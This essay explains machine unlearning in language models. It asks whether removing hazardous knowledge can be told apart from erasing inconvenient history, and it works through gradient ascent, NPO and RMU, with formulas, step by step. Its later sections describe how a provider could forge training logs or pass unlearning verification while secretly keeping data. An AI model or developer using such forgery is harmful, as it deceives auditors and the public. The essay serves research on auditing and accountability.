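# Telling Safety Unlearning Apart from the Erasure of History in Language Models

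## What unlearning is, and what would count as erasing history

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that chosen knowledge or training data no longer affects what the model does. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces the early research to European privacy law. The "right to be forgotten" lets people ask a company to delete their data, but it was unclear what deletion should mean once the company had trained a model on that data. Researchers have since proposed using unlearning for copyrighted books, outdated facts and dangerous knowledge.

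The developer of a large language model might receive two requests. A health agency wants to remove instructions for making a pathogen spread more easily. A government wants to remove information about a massacre that its own soldiers committed and that it denies. The engineers can handle both requests the same way: collect texts on the subject, run an unlearning procedure, check that the model now fails questions about the subject, and release it. Most people would call the first removal a precaution and the second a falsification of the record. It is much less clear whether an outsider with access to the model, or even to the code and test scores, could tell which of the two had taken place.

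### How a model holds knowledge, and how engineers try to take it out

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict the next word in a passage of text. During training, an algorithm goes through an enormous collection of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to give the actual next word a higher probability. The model picks up facts through this process, without anyone entering them. If thousands of passages describe soldiers firing on a crowd in a certain square, training adjusts the weights so that such words become likely after the square's name, and the model can then answer a question about what happened there.

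That makes deletion difficult. Liu's example is "Biden is the US president", a fact scattered through so many news articles, books and casual messages that nobody could realistically list every occurrence. Removing it from the model itself is even harder. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) stress that a model, unlike a database, has no entry for engineers to find and delete.

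Engineers identify the knowledge to remove by collecting texts or questions about it, called the *forget set*. The *retain set* is the collection on which the model's behavior should not change. For the pathogen request, the forget set might hold papers on viral enhancement and the retain set ordinary biology. For the massacre, the forget set might hold witness accounts and press reports, and the retain set the rest of the country's history. *Adjacent knowledge* is material from the same field that should survive, such as vaccine research in the pathogen case or the protests before the shooting in the massacre case.

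*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the strict definition of successful unlearning, which compares the result with a model trained from scratch without the data to be forgotten. The training data D is divided into that data, the forget set F, and everything else, the retain set R. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so training on R can produce many slightly different models, each with some probability. Q is the distribution of these retrained models, and P is the distribution of models the unlearning procedure produces. *Exact unlearning* requires P = Q, while *approximate unlearning* requires only Dist(P, Q) ≤ τ, where Dist is a chosen measure of distance and τ is a tolerance.

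Retraining a model without the forget set is the sure way to unlearn it, but it is expensive. A scheme called SISA makes retraining cheaper by splitting the training data into N parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers, so a deletion request requires retraining only one of them. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that such approaches generally break down at modern scale, and Bogen and colleagues add that a developer cannot apply them afterward to a model trained in the ordinary way. So unlearning in language models usually means training the finished model further to make the forget-set answers less probable or scramble the internal signals behind them. Liu calls this "empirical" unlearning because it comes with no guarantee about the original training data.

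Both requests also fit the strict definition badly, because each names a subject rather than a list of documents. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes requests to forget particular text sequences from requests to forget an entity, such as a person or a book. Engineers usually turn an entity request into a text request by assembling sample texts about the entity, so somebody has to decide what the entity includes. For the massacre, that could mean deciding whether to include the commander's later career or the hospital's admission figures for that week. Yoon and colleagues meet the same difficulty with safety requests, where forgetting how to build a bomb might mean removing only the step-by-step instructions, or a good deal of chemistry as well.

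They would like researchers to stop calling such work unlearning, because a policy about what the model should answer defines the target. The wider usage is common in safety research and will probably last. But the point about policy applies equally to both requests. In each, a person decided what belongs in the forget set, and no one can tell from the training data whether that person had a good reason.

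### Four causes of the same blank answer

Now imagine a user who asks the released model about the massacre and reads that there is no record of such an event.

One possible cause is *removal*, which means the knowledge is no longer in the weights and nobody can bring it back without teaching it to the model again. *Suppression* can produce the same reply, but the weights still hold the knowledge and the model refuses, evades or answers falsely. Some methods train the model to give a false replacement. Liu describes an attempt to unlearn Harry Potter with invented passages, such as ones in which Harry studies baking instead of magic. A government might well prefer that kind of result, because a fluent false paragraph about a riot arouses less suspicion than a refusal.

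*Data filtering* happens earlier. The developer leaves material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing a model's weights to the public. Moonshot says it reduced the model's hacking skills. A developer could leave out accounts of a massacre in the same way.

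Sometimes a model's knowledge of history has a gap that the developer did nothing to create. If officials have spent decades removing accounts of a massacre from one language's websites and newspapers, a model trained on what remains will reproduce the gap, and the developer may not know it exists.

Bogen and colleagues argue that policymakers and researchers too often treat removal and suppression as interchangeable, though neither guarantees the other. Removal means eliminating the effect of particular training data, while suppression means making unwanted outputs less likely, through further training or filters placed around the model. Their example for removal is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. It still draws something very like Mickey Mouse, because the pictures included people's personal photographs of him. Similarly, a developer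 could remove every press report of the massacre from the training data, and the model might still describe it because a memoir or a footnote mentioned it.

Suppression leaves the information in place and may even depend on it. As Bogen and colleagues point out, a filter that blocks Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the system as a whole still holds the information. The same is true of a filter that blocks information about a massacre, which gives anyone who later looks for it a slightly better chance of finding it.

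The survey *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) sorts unlearning methods by whether engineers intend to remove knowledge or only to suppress its effects, and observes that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it. Intention here means the technical aim, regardless of whether the client is a health agency or a propaganda ministry. A method's label is therefore a poor guide to what happened to the weights. A better guide is a *relearning test*, in which researchers briefly train the unlearned model and see how quickly the knowledge returns. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which a little extra training, or just storing the weights at lower numerical precision, exposed material that researchers had assumed the model had forgotten.

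### Deleting, blocking and *damnatio memoriae*

In *Machine Unlearning*, the philosopher Floridi (2023) made a related distinction between *deleting* information, which makes it unavailable, and *blocking* it, which leaves it in existence but makes it inaccessible. After the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, the UK's data protection regulator required the company to delete the data it held. In the 2014 Google Spain case, by contrast, the EU's Court of Justice only made Google leave a man's financial history out of its search results. The information stayed where it was, and users who were outside the EU or used software to disguise their location could still reach it.

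Floridi welcomed unlearning because it seemed to offer something like real deletion for AI models. Until then, a model's owners had to scrap it, retrain it at great cost, or block certain answers. Blocking is cheap and easy to reverse, but determined users can often extract the blocked answers anyway.

Unlearning turns a model that gives out undesirable information into one that does not, and someone has to decide what is undesirable. Floridi also warned that if autocrats decide, editing away information could become "a massive *damnatio memoriae* of 1984 proportions". *Damnatio memoriae* refers to the Roman practice of striking a disgraced person from the public record, and *1984* is George Orwell's novel about a state that rewrites its past.

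Floridi bases this argument on what the tool could do, and had no example of misuse to cite. The argument also depends on unlearning working. If unlearning only suppresses information, the censor gets something closer to a block, which a later owner of the weights might undo, whereas true removal is lasting. This is uncomfortable for safety researchers, because any method that removes pathogen instructions more permanently may do the same when used to remove knowledge of a massacre.

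Some developers of new methods now acknowledge in their ethics statements that unlearning can be misused. *Replay What Matters* (2026) describes it as dual-use because people could use it to suppress information or obscure accountability. *CATA* (2026) mentions that it could hide a model's behaviour and evidence about biased training data. Neither statement cites a specific case.

Floridi set aside content that is illegal in itself and concentrated on lawful content that infringes privacy or intellectual property, to keep his "delete culture" separate from censorship. This distinction needs more care than he gave it, because a state can make any mention of the massacre a crime and then ask for deletion on ordinary legal grounds.

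### Target and reason

*Safety unlearning* is unlearning aimed at knowledge that would materially help someone cause serious harm. *Historical erasure* is making a model unable or unwilling to report a documented event, person or act because the record is inconvenient to someone with power. Safety unlearning is defined only by what it targets, while the definition of historical erasure also includes why it is done. Historical erasure doesn't require unlearning, since suppression or filtering works just as well.

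The stated reason for removing information is an unreliable test, because censors also cite harm. The essay *the censorship of history and the fragility of power* recounts how a judge in wartime suppressed a film about a massacre. The judge accepted that the massacre had happened ("History is history and fact is fact") but feared that the film would weaken loyalty to Great Britain, an ally. Even if he was sincere, this was erasure in the sense above, because the harm he feared was in what audiences would think of a government. Learning that a massacre took place gives nobody the ability to commit one, whereas instructions for altering a pathogen do harm by giving a person an ability they lacked.

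The two targets may also differ in how well they survive unlearning. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, doubt that unlearning can fully control dangerous capabilities, because a model may rebuild them from harmless knowledge that it kept. A capable model can reason from the general laws of chemistry towards a synthesis route, but it cannot derive from general knowledge that soldiers shot people in a particular square on a particular night. If the scattered references to a massacre are gone too, the model has probably lost its knowledge of the event permanently.

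Users also differ in whether they can restore what was unlearned. Bogen and colleagues note that a person can paste unlearned material into the prompt, and the model can then reason about it as before. This requires knowing what to paste, so it is possible for someone with half a recipe but not for a student who has never heard of the massacre.

The definitions still leave some cases unresolved, and the hardest is probably the history of a state weapons programme. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge. Its biosecurity part deliberately covers historical bioweapons and bioterrorism, including the methods, strains and delivery systems that attackers used. A safety team can reasonably worry about these details, but an inquiry into a state's anthrax programme might describe the delivery system in one sentence and name the officials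 who ordered its use on prisoners in the next. A developer who puts the inquiry into a forget set risks removing both from the model. Li and colleagues suggest reducing the drawbacks of unlearning by giving approved users, such as virologists, access to the unrestricted model. But then only people whom the developer, or the state, chose to approve would have access to the model's knowledge of the programme's history.

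Privacy produces another hard case. A retired officer might invoke the right to be forgotten to have a model unlearn his name, which is both personal data and part of the record of what his unit did. The GDPR makes exceptions for the public interest, so somebody would have to weigh his privacy against the public's interest in that record. A third case concerns developers. Barez and colleagues suggest that unlearning could make a misaligned system less able to manipulate its overseers by removing its knowledge of its own situation, which can include knowledge about its creators. A company with an embarrassing accident in its past could define that knowledge broadly enough to include the accident.

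### What an outsider would have to find out

Someone who suspects that a released model has lost a piece of history faces three questions, and answering one does not settle the others.

A blank answer is weak evidence that the developer removed something, because every model lacks countless facts. An *unlearning trace*, a measurable sign in a model's outputs or internal activations that it has been through unlearning, would be stronger evidence. However, filtering and inherited censorship involve no unlearning, so a model with no trace may still have gaps in its knowledge of history.

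A gap in a model's knowledge of the anthrax programme could be what the developer meant to remove, or it could be damage that spread from a neighbouring target in microbiology. To tell which, an investigator would have to test what the model has lost and what it still knows. The gap looks like safety work if the model can still name the victims and has lost only the delivery system, but it looks more like the erasure of history if the model has lost the victims and can still explain the delivery system.

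Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe a removal request as a set of specifications, including the target and the authority behind the request. They distinguish the party that asks for the change from those that approve it and carry it out, though one party may hold several of these roles. A health agency and a propaganda ministry would fill in these specifications very differently, but a developer can release the weights without them, so someone who has only the weights may not be able to tell why something was removed. Archives have long faced the same problem with paper files. An archive that lawfully destroys a file does so under a *disposal authority*, a formal permission that gives reasons and names a responsible body, so the reason stays on record after the file is gone.

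## Why an unlearning method cannot see the purpose of a deletion

To run an unlearning procedure, an engineer supplies a trained model, a forget set, usually a retain set, and a few numerical settings. The inputs don't include the reason for the request, whether it came from a health agency or a propaganda ministry. Purpose might still show up indirectly if the mathematics worked differently on different kinds of knowledge. Whether it does depends on what the procedures compute, and gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and representation misdirection are good examples to examine. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) compares twelve methods, including these three and several of their variants.

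### Gradient ascent

In ordinary training, an algorithm calculates a number called the loss, which is high when the model predicts a text badly, and adjusts the weights to bring it down. Write π_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives to the words y after the words x. The training loss is −log π_θ(y|x), so it falls as the real text becomes more probable. Gradient ascent reverses the sign. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

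L_GA(θ) = average over (x, y) in F of log π_θ(y|x)

where F is the forget set. For one update, the computer takes some pairs from F and works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would make y more or less probable after x. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that makes y less probable. If x is "That night the soldiers" and y is "fired on the crowd", the weights shift against those words. If x is half a step from a toxin protocol and y is the other half, they shift against those.

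This loss has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, and the updates don't get smaller as it falls. In a simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues analyse, the size of an update is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the answer. Ordinary training pushes p towards 1, so the updates shrink towards zero, but gradient ascent pushes p towards 0, so they stay at full size long after the model has stopped giving the answer. The model soon produces gibberish on every subject, which Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic collapse.

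Engineers therefore add a retain term. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, the combined loss is L_GA + λ·L_R, where λ sets how much the retain set counts. L_R can be the ordinary training loss on the retain texts or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's next-word probabilities on those texts have drifted from the original model's. Each update lowers the probability of the forget texts while holding the model steady on the retain texts. Someone also chooses the retain set, but it only lists what to protect.

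### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to slow the collapse. They started from preference optimization, a way of training chatbots on pairs of answers in which a person has marked one as better. They dropped the better answer and treated every text in the forget set as a worse one. The "preference" in the name therefore records nothing except that somebody put the text in F. The loss is

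L_NPO(θ) = average over (x, y) in F of (2/β) · log(1 + (π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))^β)

Here π_ref is the text's probability under a frozen copy of the original model, so the ratio r = π_θ/π_ref starts at 1 and falls as unlearning proceeds. One NPO update on a text is the gradient-ascent update multiplied by a weight W = 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where β is a positive setting that controls how soon W falls. W starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes improbable, so texts that the model has already unlearned contribute less and less. If β is close to zero, W stays near 1 and NPO is nearly the same as gradient ascent.

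For example, a forget set might contain two answers, with β = 0.1. One is about the conditions in which a bacterium makes a toxin, and the original model gave it with probability 0.2. The other is about how many people the soldiers shot, and the original model gave it with probability 0.5. After some updates, the probabilities are 0.002 and 0.005. The ratio of new to original probability is 0.01 for both, and 0.01^0.1 is about 0.631, so the loss for each answer has fallen from 20 × log(2), or about 13.9, to 20 × log(1.631), or about 9.8.

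| Ratio of new to old probability | Change in gradient-ascent loss | NPO loss | Weight W on the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 13.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | 9.8 | 0.77 |
| 0.0000000001 | −23.0 | 1.9 | 0.18 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its words. For a twenty-word answer, cutting each word's probability to a little under a third of its original value is enough to produce that result.

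Every figure in the table is the same for the toxin and the massacre. But the words of a text determine which weights change, and one text may need many more updates than another to reach a given ratio. Any argument that subject matter affects unlearning has to start from these two differences.

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When they unlearned a tenth of the authors, NPO with a retain term was the only method that came close to a retrained model on the forget set while keeping most of the model's general ability. Surprisingly, giving the retain term more weight also improved the forgetting, up to a point. They guess that the retain term preserves the form of an answer while NPO suppresses the facts in it. The unlearned model then writes fluent sentences in the right form but with the wrong details. A retrained model would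 do roughly the same, and a propaganda ministry might want the same result.

In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used NPO on both kinds of target. They asked the model Zephyr-7B-beta two questions before and after unlearning: which bacteria would produce a toxin in a cornfield, and what is the full name of a geology author born in Karachi. Before unlearning, the model gave a harmful answer about the bacteria and the correct (invented) name for the author. Afterwards, its replies were harmless and irrelevant, and it said the author's name "is not mentioned".

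### Representation misdirection

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced alongside the WMDP benchmark, leaves the output probabilities alone and works on activations. These are the lists of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next as it processes a text. The loss has two parts:

L_forget = average over texts in F of (1/n) · Σ_t ‖M_new(t) − c·u‖²

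L_retain = average over texts in R of (1/n) · Σ_t ‖M_new(t) − M_old(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

Here R is the retain set, t runs over the n tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text, and M_new(t) and M_old(t) are the activations at one chosen layer in the updated and the original model. The squared double bars give the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The vector u is a list of random numbers, rescaled to length 1, that the program draws at the start and keeps fixed. The setting c multiplies u, and α weights the retain term.

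One update changes the weights in three neighbouring layers so that activations on forget texts move towards the point c·u, while those on retain texts stay near where they were. Li and colleagues suggest that later layers then have trouble processing the oversized activations, so the model's answer becomes incoherent. Their size does seem to matter, since *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) concludes that RMU can work well when c is larger than the usual length of the activations on forget texts.

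The point c·u is generated randomly and contains no information about pathogens. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as collapsing the forget set's representations to a single point. With one u, training would push the representations of passages about the toxin and passages about the massacre toward the same point. To unlearn several subjects, Li and colleagues alternate between them, updating the model on biosecurity texts and then on cybersecurity texts. An engineer could add a massacre to that rotation by adding another file of texts, and the rest of the run would still be genuine safety work.

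In their own run, the biosecurity forget set consisted of research papers from PubMed, a database of medical literature. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 63.7% to 31.2% (guessing gives 25%), while its score on a broad knowledge test fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. They had also collected biology texts for the retain set, but found that RMU worked better with a retain set unlike the forget set, because such a set was less likely to reteach the material the model was meant to forget. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the model also lost some knowledge of introductory virology.

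An outsider who also obtained the settings probably could not infer the topic from them, because the best setting depends heavily on the model. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) let their program learn the best α for each model, and the values ranged from 0.41 to 78. The result is a poor clue to the topic for the same reason. When they ran standard RMU on hazardous knowledge, a score combining forgetting with general ability rose from 0.28 to 0.40 for Mistral-7B but stayed at 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B.

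### The case that subject matter still counts

The argument so far concerns only the formulas, and results sometimes clearly differ by subject. When Atil and colleagues tried an RMU-like loss on toxic language, toxicity fell by only 2–3%, against 6–24% with a loss they built for the purpose. Their explanation is that models recall facts along a fairly structured path, while signs of toxicity run through many layers. Facts about a toxin and facts about a massacre are both knowledge, so this difference doesn't separate them, though another might.

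Hazardous knowledge is largely procedural (quantities, temperatures, the order of steps), and much of it appears only in specialist papers. Knowledge of a famous massacre is declarative, appears in newspapers, memoirs, songs and encyclopedias, and is tied to many other facts. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. A censor who wants a model to forget a massacre must likewise decide what to do about the minister who resigned over it and the sanctions that followed. This suggests that a famous event would be much harder to remove than a laboratory protocol, and that the attempt would visibly damage the model.

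*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) supplies the theory for this argument. Let A(D) be the model trained on data D. *Untraining* a forget set F means producing A(D∖F), the model retrained without F, as in the strict definition that Yoon and colleagues defend. *Unlearning* a concept, in the paper's narrower sense, means producing A(D∖F_full), where F_full contains every example of the concept in the training data, including those not in F.

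They illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes. Someone asks to delete two circles and a star. After untraining, the model gets the star wrong because the data contain few other stars. It still gets the two circles right because it can learn about circles from the many that remain. After unlearning the concept "circle or star", it gets all circles and stars wrong.

An example's memorization score is the probability that a model gets the example right after training on all the data, minus the probability that it gets it right after training on all the data except that example. Suppose the example is a single newspaper report of a famous massacre. If the model gives the correct date with probability 0.99 whether or not the report is in the training data, the score is zero, and untraining the report means changing nothing. Triantafillou and colleagues likewise say that for a forget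 set of examples the model never memorized, the correct procedure is to leave the model as it is.

One method builds this principle into its loss. In *Forgetting-MarI*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) imagine a model trained on two articles about the same event, one from the *New York Times* that the developer had no right to use and one from the *Washington Post* that it had the right to use. They want to remove the phrasing and perspective specific to the *Times* article but keep the event, because the *Post* reports it too. Their loss compares the model's average next-word predictions on the retain texts alone with those on the retain and forget texts together, and penalises the difference. If the forget texts add nothing to the retain texts, the penalty is zero. A developer who used this method with a broad retain set would probably find it hard to delete a famous massacre even on purpose.

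I think this is the strongest evidence that a method can respond to content.

However, the protection depends on how many retained texts repeat the fact and on a developer choosing to use the method. Xu and colleagues point out that gradient ascent and NPO try to remove everything in the forget set, including facts that the retained sources share, and rely on the retain term to counteract this.

### Obscure events and well-known science

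The argument is much weaker for events that are not famous. A shooting in a village might be recorded in the training data only in one commission's report. Knowledge of the shooting is declarative, but it is as confined as any laboratory protocol. The model might give the correct date with probability 0.9 if trained on the report and 0.05 if not, so the memorization score is high. Few other facts depend on the shooting, so untraining the report would remove the model's knowledge of it and leave almost everything else intact. *Forgetting-MarI* would also remove that knowledge, because no retained text supports it.

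By contrast, well-known science, such as how viruses enter cells or how nerve agents block an enzyme, appears in thousands of textbooks and is closely tied to the rest of medicine. A safety team trying to remove it would have the same difficulty as a censor trying to remove a famous massacre. These methods respond to how often a fact recurs and how much else is tied to it, and both hazards and historical events can be high or low on either measure.

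The distinction between procedures and facts is also unreliable. A model can answer many of WMDP's multiple-choice questions by recalling a fact, while a historian's stage-by-stage account of how a secret police force organised deportations is procedural.

A censor can also go beyond untraining. Safety teams usually have to, because nobody can list every text that bears on a pathogen, and Ataee and Triantafillou accordingly class WMDP as a test of unlearning and TOFU as closer to untraining. A ministry that wants to remove all knowledge of a massacre from a model also needs the removal to reach beyond the texts it collected. Both will meet the same technical obstacles. Triantafillou and colleagues describe work in which gradient ascent and NPO stopped a model from producing a target sentence, but the model still produced paraphrases because some of the lost probability had moved to them.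 A method that generalises further would solve this problem for both the ministry and the safety team.

A partial forget set does not determine which concept an unlearning method should remove when it generalises beyond the given examples. Fifty accounts of a shooting in a square are examples of that massacre, of that year's protests, of misconduct by the army, and of events in the square. How much of this disappears depends on the method, the model and the retain set.

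Still, anyone who reads fifty witness accounts in a forget set will know roughly what the developer was doing. The forget set is much more informative than the code or the loss, provided it is the one the developer actually used.

### When the text does not settle the harm

Even a genuine forget set can be hard to judge, because much hazardous knowledge is *dual-use*, meaning the same information serves good and bad ends. Barez and colleagues give the example of detailed information about software vulnerabilities, which security professionals need and attackers can exploit. The text is the same in both cases, and whether it does harm depends on who reads it and what that person does next. A loss function that takes only the text as input cannot include those facts.

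Barez and colleagues also distinguish knowledge, which is often fairly local, from capabilities that a model can assemble out of harmless pieces. The target is therefore easiest to define when it is a specific training document, harder when it is knowledge spread over many documents, and hardest when the danger depends on context or on how pieces are combined. Most serious safety requests fall into the two harder categories.

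Li and colleagues could not publish truly dangerous material, so they wrote questions about its precursors, neighbours and components. An auditor who checked each item in an honest safety forget set like this one would find many that seem innocent, and a censor could use that as cover for including an innocent-looking page of history.

Removing dual-use knowledge can also make a model less safe. Barez and colleagues warn that a model without knowledge of a type of vulnerability may fail to recognise it in new code. A model without information about the symptoms of nerve-agent poisoning could not help a lawyer recognise them in survivors' statements. Someone has to weigh such losses against the danger before the unlearning procedure starts. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions for WMDP but did not unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit outweighed the damage to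 the model's general abilities.

Dual use does not excuse every deletion, though. The argument for removing a harmless-looking precursor is that somebody could combine it with other things to make a weapon, and we can ask a developer to describe how. There may be a good answer for a reagent or a laboratory technique, but it is hard to imagine one for the names of the people shot in the square. An engineer could automate part of this check with a program that rejects any forget-set passage that gives no practical help to an attacker. But somebody would have to decide what counts as help, and whoever runs the unlearning could switch the program off without affecting how well gradient ascent, NPO or RMU runs.

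## What a proof of unlearning can and cannot certify

A forget set is good evidence of what a developer wanted to remove, but only if the developer used it. A health agency that asks a developer to remove pathogen papers will want proof that the developer did so, and so will a propaganda ministry that asks it to remove accounts of a massacre. Researchers have worked on such proofs mainly for privacy law, because people who ask a company to delete their data usually can't see whether it did.

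### Why the weights are not enough

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that a model's weights cannot prove it has unlearned data, because training can produce the same weights with or without that data. The strict definition compares the result with a model retrained without the forget set, so a developer might try to prove unlearning by showing that such retraining could produce the model's weights. By the paper's argument, the original weights could pass the same test, so the developer could meet the definition without changing the model.

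Their analogy is a Lego castle built from blocks borrowed from friends. Two friends lent identical blocks, and one wants hers back. The builder gives her a spare from the other friend and leaves the castle unchanged. If the blocks differ, a builder who paints well can do the same by painting the spare to look like hers.

In a scheme called proof-of-learning, a developer could supply a training log along with the final weights. The log contains the weights at each step, the batch of examples used to compute the next weights, and the training settings. A verifier reruns the steps and checks that each result matches the logged weights to within a small tolerance ε. If the log passes and contains none of the forget set, the developer seems to have trained without it.

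The scheme was designed to guard against model theft. Someone who steals a finished model has to invent an entire log, which is hard. But a developer who only pretends to unlearn already has a genuine log and needs to alter only the steps that used the deleted data.

### Forging one step of training

In a model with a single weight w that predicts y as wx, the loss on an example (x, y) is ½(wx − y)². The gradient, the slope that sets the size and direction of each update, is (wx − y)x.

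Suppose w = 1 and the developer trains on the example (2, 5). The gradient is (2 − 5) × 2 = −6, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−6) = 1.6. Training on (3, 5) instead would have produced the same weight, because its gradient is also (3 − 5) × 3 = −6. If somebody now asks the developer to delete (2, 5), the developer can replace it with (3, 5) in the log and leave the model unchanged. The verifier reruns the step, gets 1.6 and accepts the log.

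The same swap fails on the next step. At w = 1.6, the original example gives a gradient of −3.6 and the substitute gives −0.6, so the forger needs a new substitute, such as (3, 6). The forger has to find a substitute separately for each step that used the deleted example.

Training in batches makes a log easier to forge, because each update uses the average gradient of many examples. If σ² is the total variance of the gradient across single examples, the variance for a batch of b examples is σ²/b, and the chance that the batch's gradient lies ε or more from the overall mean is at most σ²/(bε²). With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, that bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two large batches therefore tend to have nearly the same gradient even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues prove that, for data drawn from the same source, the probability that a log can be forged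 within any fixed tolerance approaches 1 as the batches grow.

They also tried it on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen example, they drew random batches from the remaining data and kept the one whose result was closest to the logged weights. With batches of 1,000, the logged and rerun weights differed by about 10⁻⁶.

A developer could also forge a training log to include data it never used. For example, a developer that left a commission's report on a massacre out of the training data could, in principle, produce a log that lists the report and use that log to answer an accusation of censorship.

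Thudi and colleagues conclude that outsiders can audit only a developer's claim to have run a particular algorithm designed to be checked. Proof that a computer carried out each step would not be enough, because the developer could actually run the forged steps. They suggest that an audit would also need to control where the data came from.

### Whether a verifier would notice

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, argue that existing forgeries are easy to catch. Rerunning a genuine training step rarely reproduces the logged weights exactly, because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. A forgery can escape detection only if its error is no larger than these differences.

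They measured the noise in four small models, including a text model with about 658,000 parameters, and then forged steps with the published methods. When the forger had to replace every example in a batch, the error at ordinary precision was at least 10,000 times the noise. When only one example needed replacing, the error ranged from about ten to nearly 100,000 times the noise. For the digit network with batches of 1,000, honest reruns differed by about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of processor and 10⁻⁷ on a different type, so the 10⁻⁶ error that Thudi and colleagues reached would probably be distinguishable from this noise.

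The verifier has to know how much noise to expect, though. In an example from Suliman and colleagues, a verifier sets the tolerance at 10⁻⁸ after testing one type of processor, then rejects a genuine log from another type because the difference can reach 10⁻⁶. A looser tolerance lets more forgeries through. Baluta and colleagues had earlier required zero error, which is possible only if the verifier has the original hardware and software. Forgery errors came closest to the noise in bfloat16, a low-precision number format that developers commonly use for large language models. In that format, replacing one example in a batch of 100 sometimes produced an error no larger than the noise.

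Forging was easiest for examples the model already predicted well, because training on them hardly changes the weights. By that reasoning, one more newspaper report of a famous massacre would be easier to swap out late in training than the only report of a village shooting. But a developer who wanted to hide every report of the famous massacre would have to forge far more steps.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approach the problem through geometry. In the one-weight example, every point on the curve y = x + 6/x has a gradient of −6 at w = 1, so there are infinitely many perfect substitutes, but they are still rare. Of the points with x between 1 and 6 and y between 0 and 10, about 0.07% have a gradient within 0.01 of −6, and that share shrinks in proportion to the tolerance.

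Dixit and colleagues prove the same proportional shrinkage for linear regression and one-layer networks. For a wider class of models, they bound the size of the set of forgeries by a quantity that scales as ε^((d−r)/2), where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which changing the point barely affects the gradient. If d = 10 and r = 2, making the tolerance ε ten times smaller makes the bound 10,000 times smaller. They argue that a forger must therefore use unusual data, which a statistical test on the logged batches could expose.

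This is reassuring about forgeries found by chance, but not about a forger who can solve for a substitute, as with the curve above. The test also works only if the verifier can see the batches and knows what ordinary data look like. The bound treats data as points in a continuous space, so it is unclear how well it applies to text. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that a dishonest provider can pass both main kinds of verification, including the strictest reruns, while keeping information it claims to have deleted.

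An outsider studying a released language model normally has no log and can only question the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) ranks such behavioral checks as the weakest level of assurance. A model can also pass one test of unlearning and fail another, as Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, so a provider can publish whichever result suits it.

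Looking inside the model is better than checking only its outputs. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) found in experiments on image models that correct-looking outputs did not show that the model had changed internally. Its verifier compares activations before and after unlearning, and its average accuracy was 98.9% in one group of tests and 94.9% in another. But the verifier needs the original model and the list of deleted data, and someone who suspects that a developer has secretly removed a model's knowledge of a massacre is unlikely to have either.

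### When the order of training matters

All these checks assume that unlearning can leave a model as if it had never trained on the data. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) shows that some common methods often can't do this. Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on instructions, then on safe behavior. Two models that go through the same stages in a different order can end up with different weights.

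Yu and colleagues study *local* unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local when the engineer adds no retain term. Their theorem concerns gradient ascent in linear regression with more weights than the data can pin down. One model trains on dataset A and then B, the other on B and then A, and Δ₀ is the difference between their weights. If both then unlearn the same forget set in the same way, the difference after t steps is

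Δ_t = (I + M)^t · Δ₀

where I is the identity matrix and M depends on the forget set and the step size. In a direction where M multiplies by 0.1, each step enlarges the difference by 10%, so a difference of 0.01 grows to about 1.17 after 50 steps. The two models' predictions move apart exponentially, and after enough steps at most one of them can be close to the retrained model.

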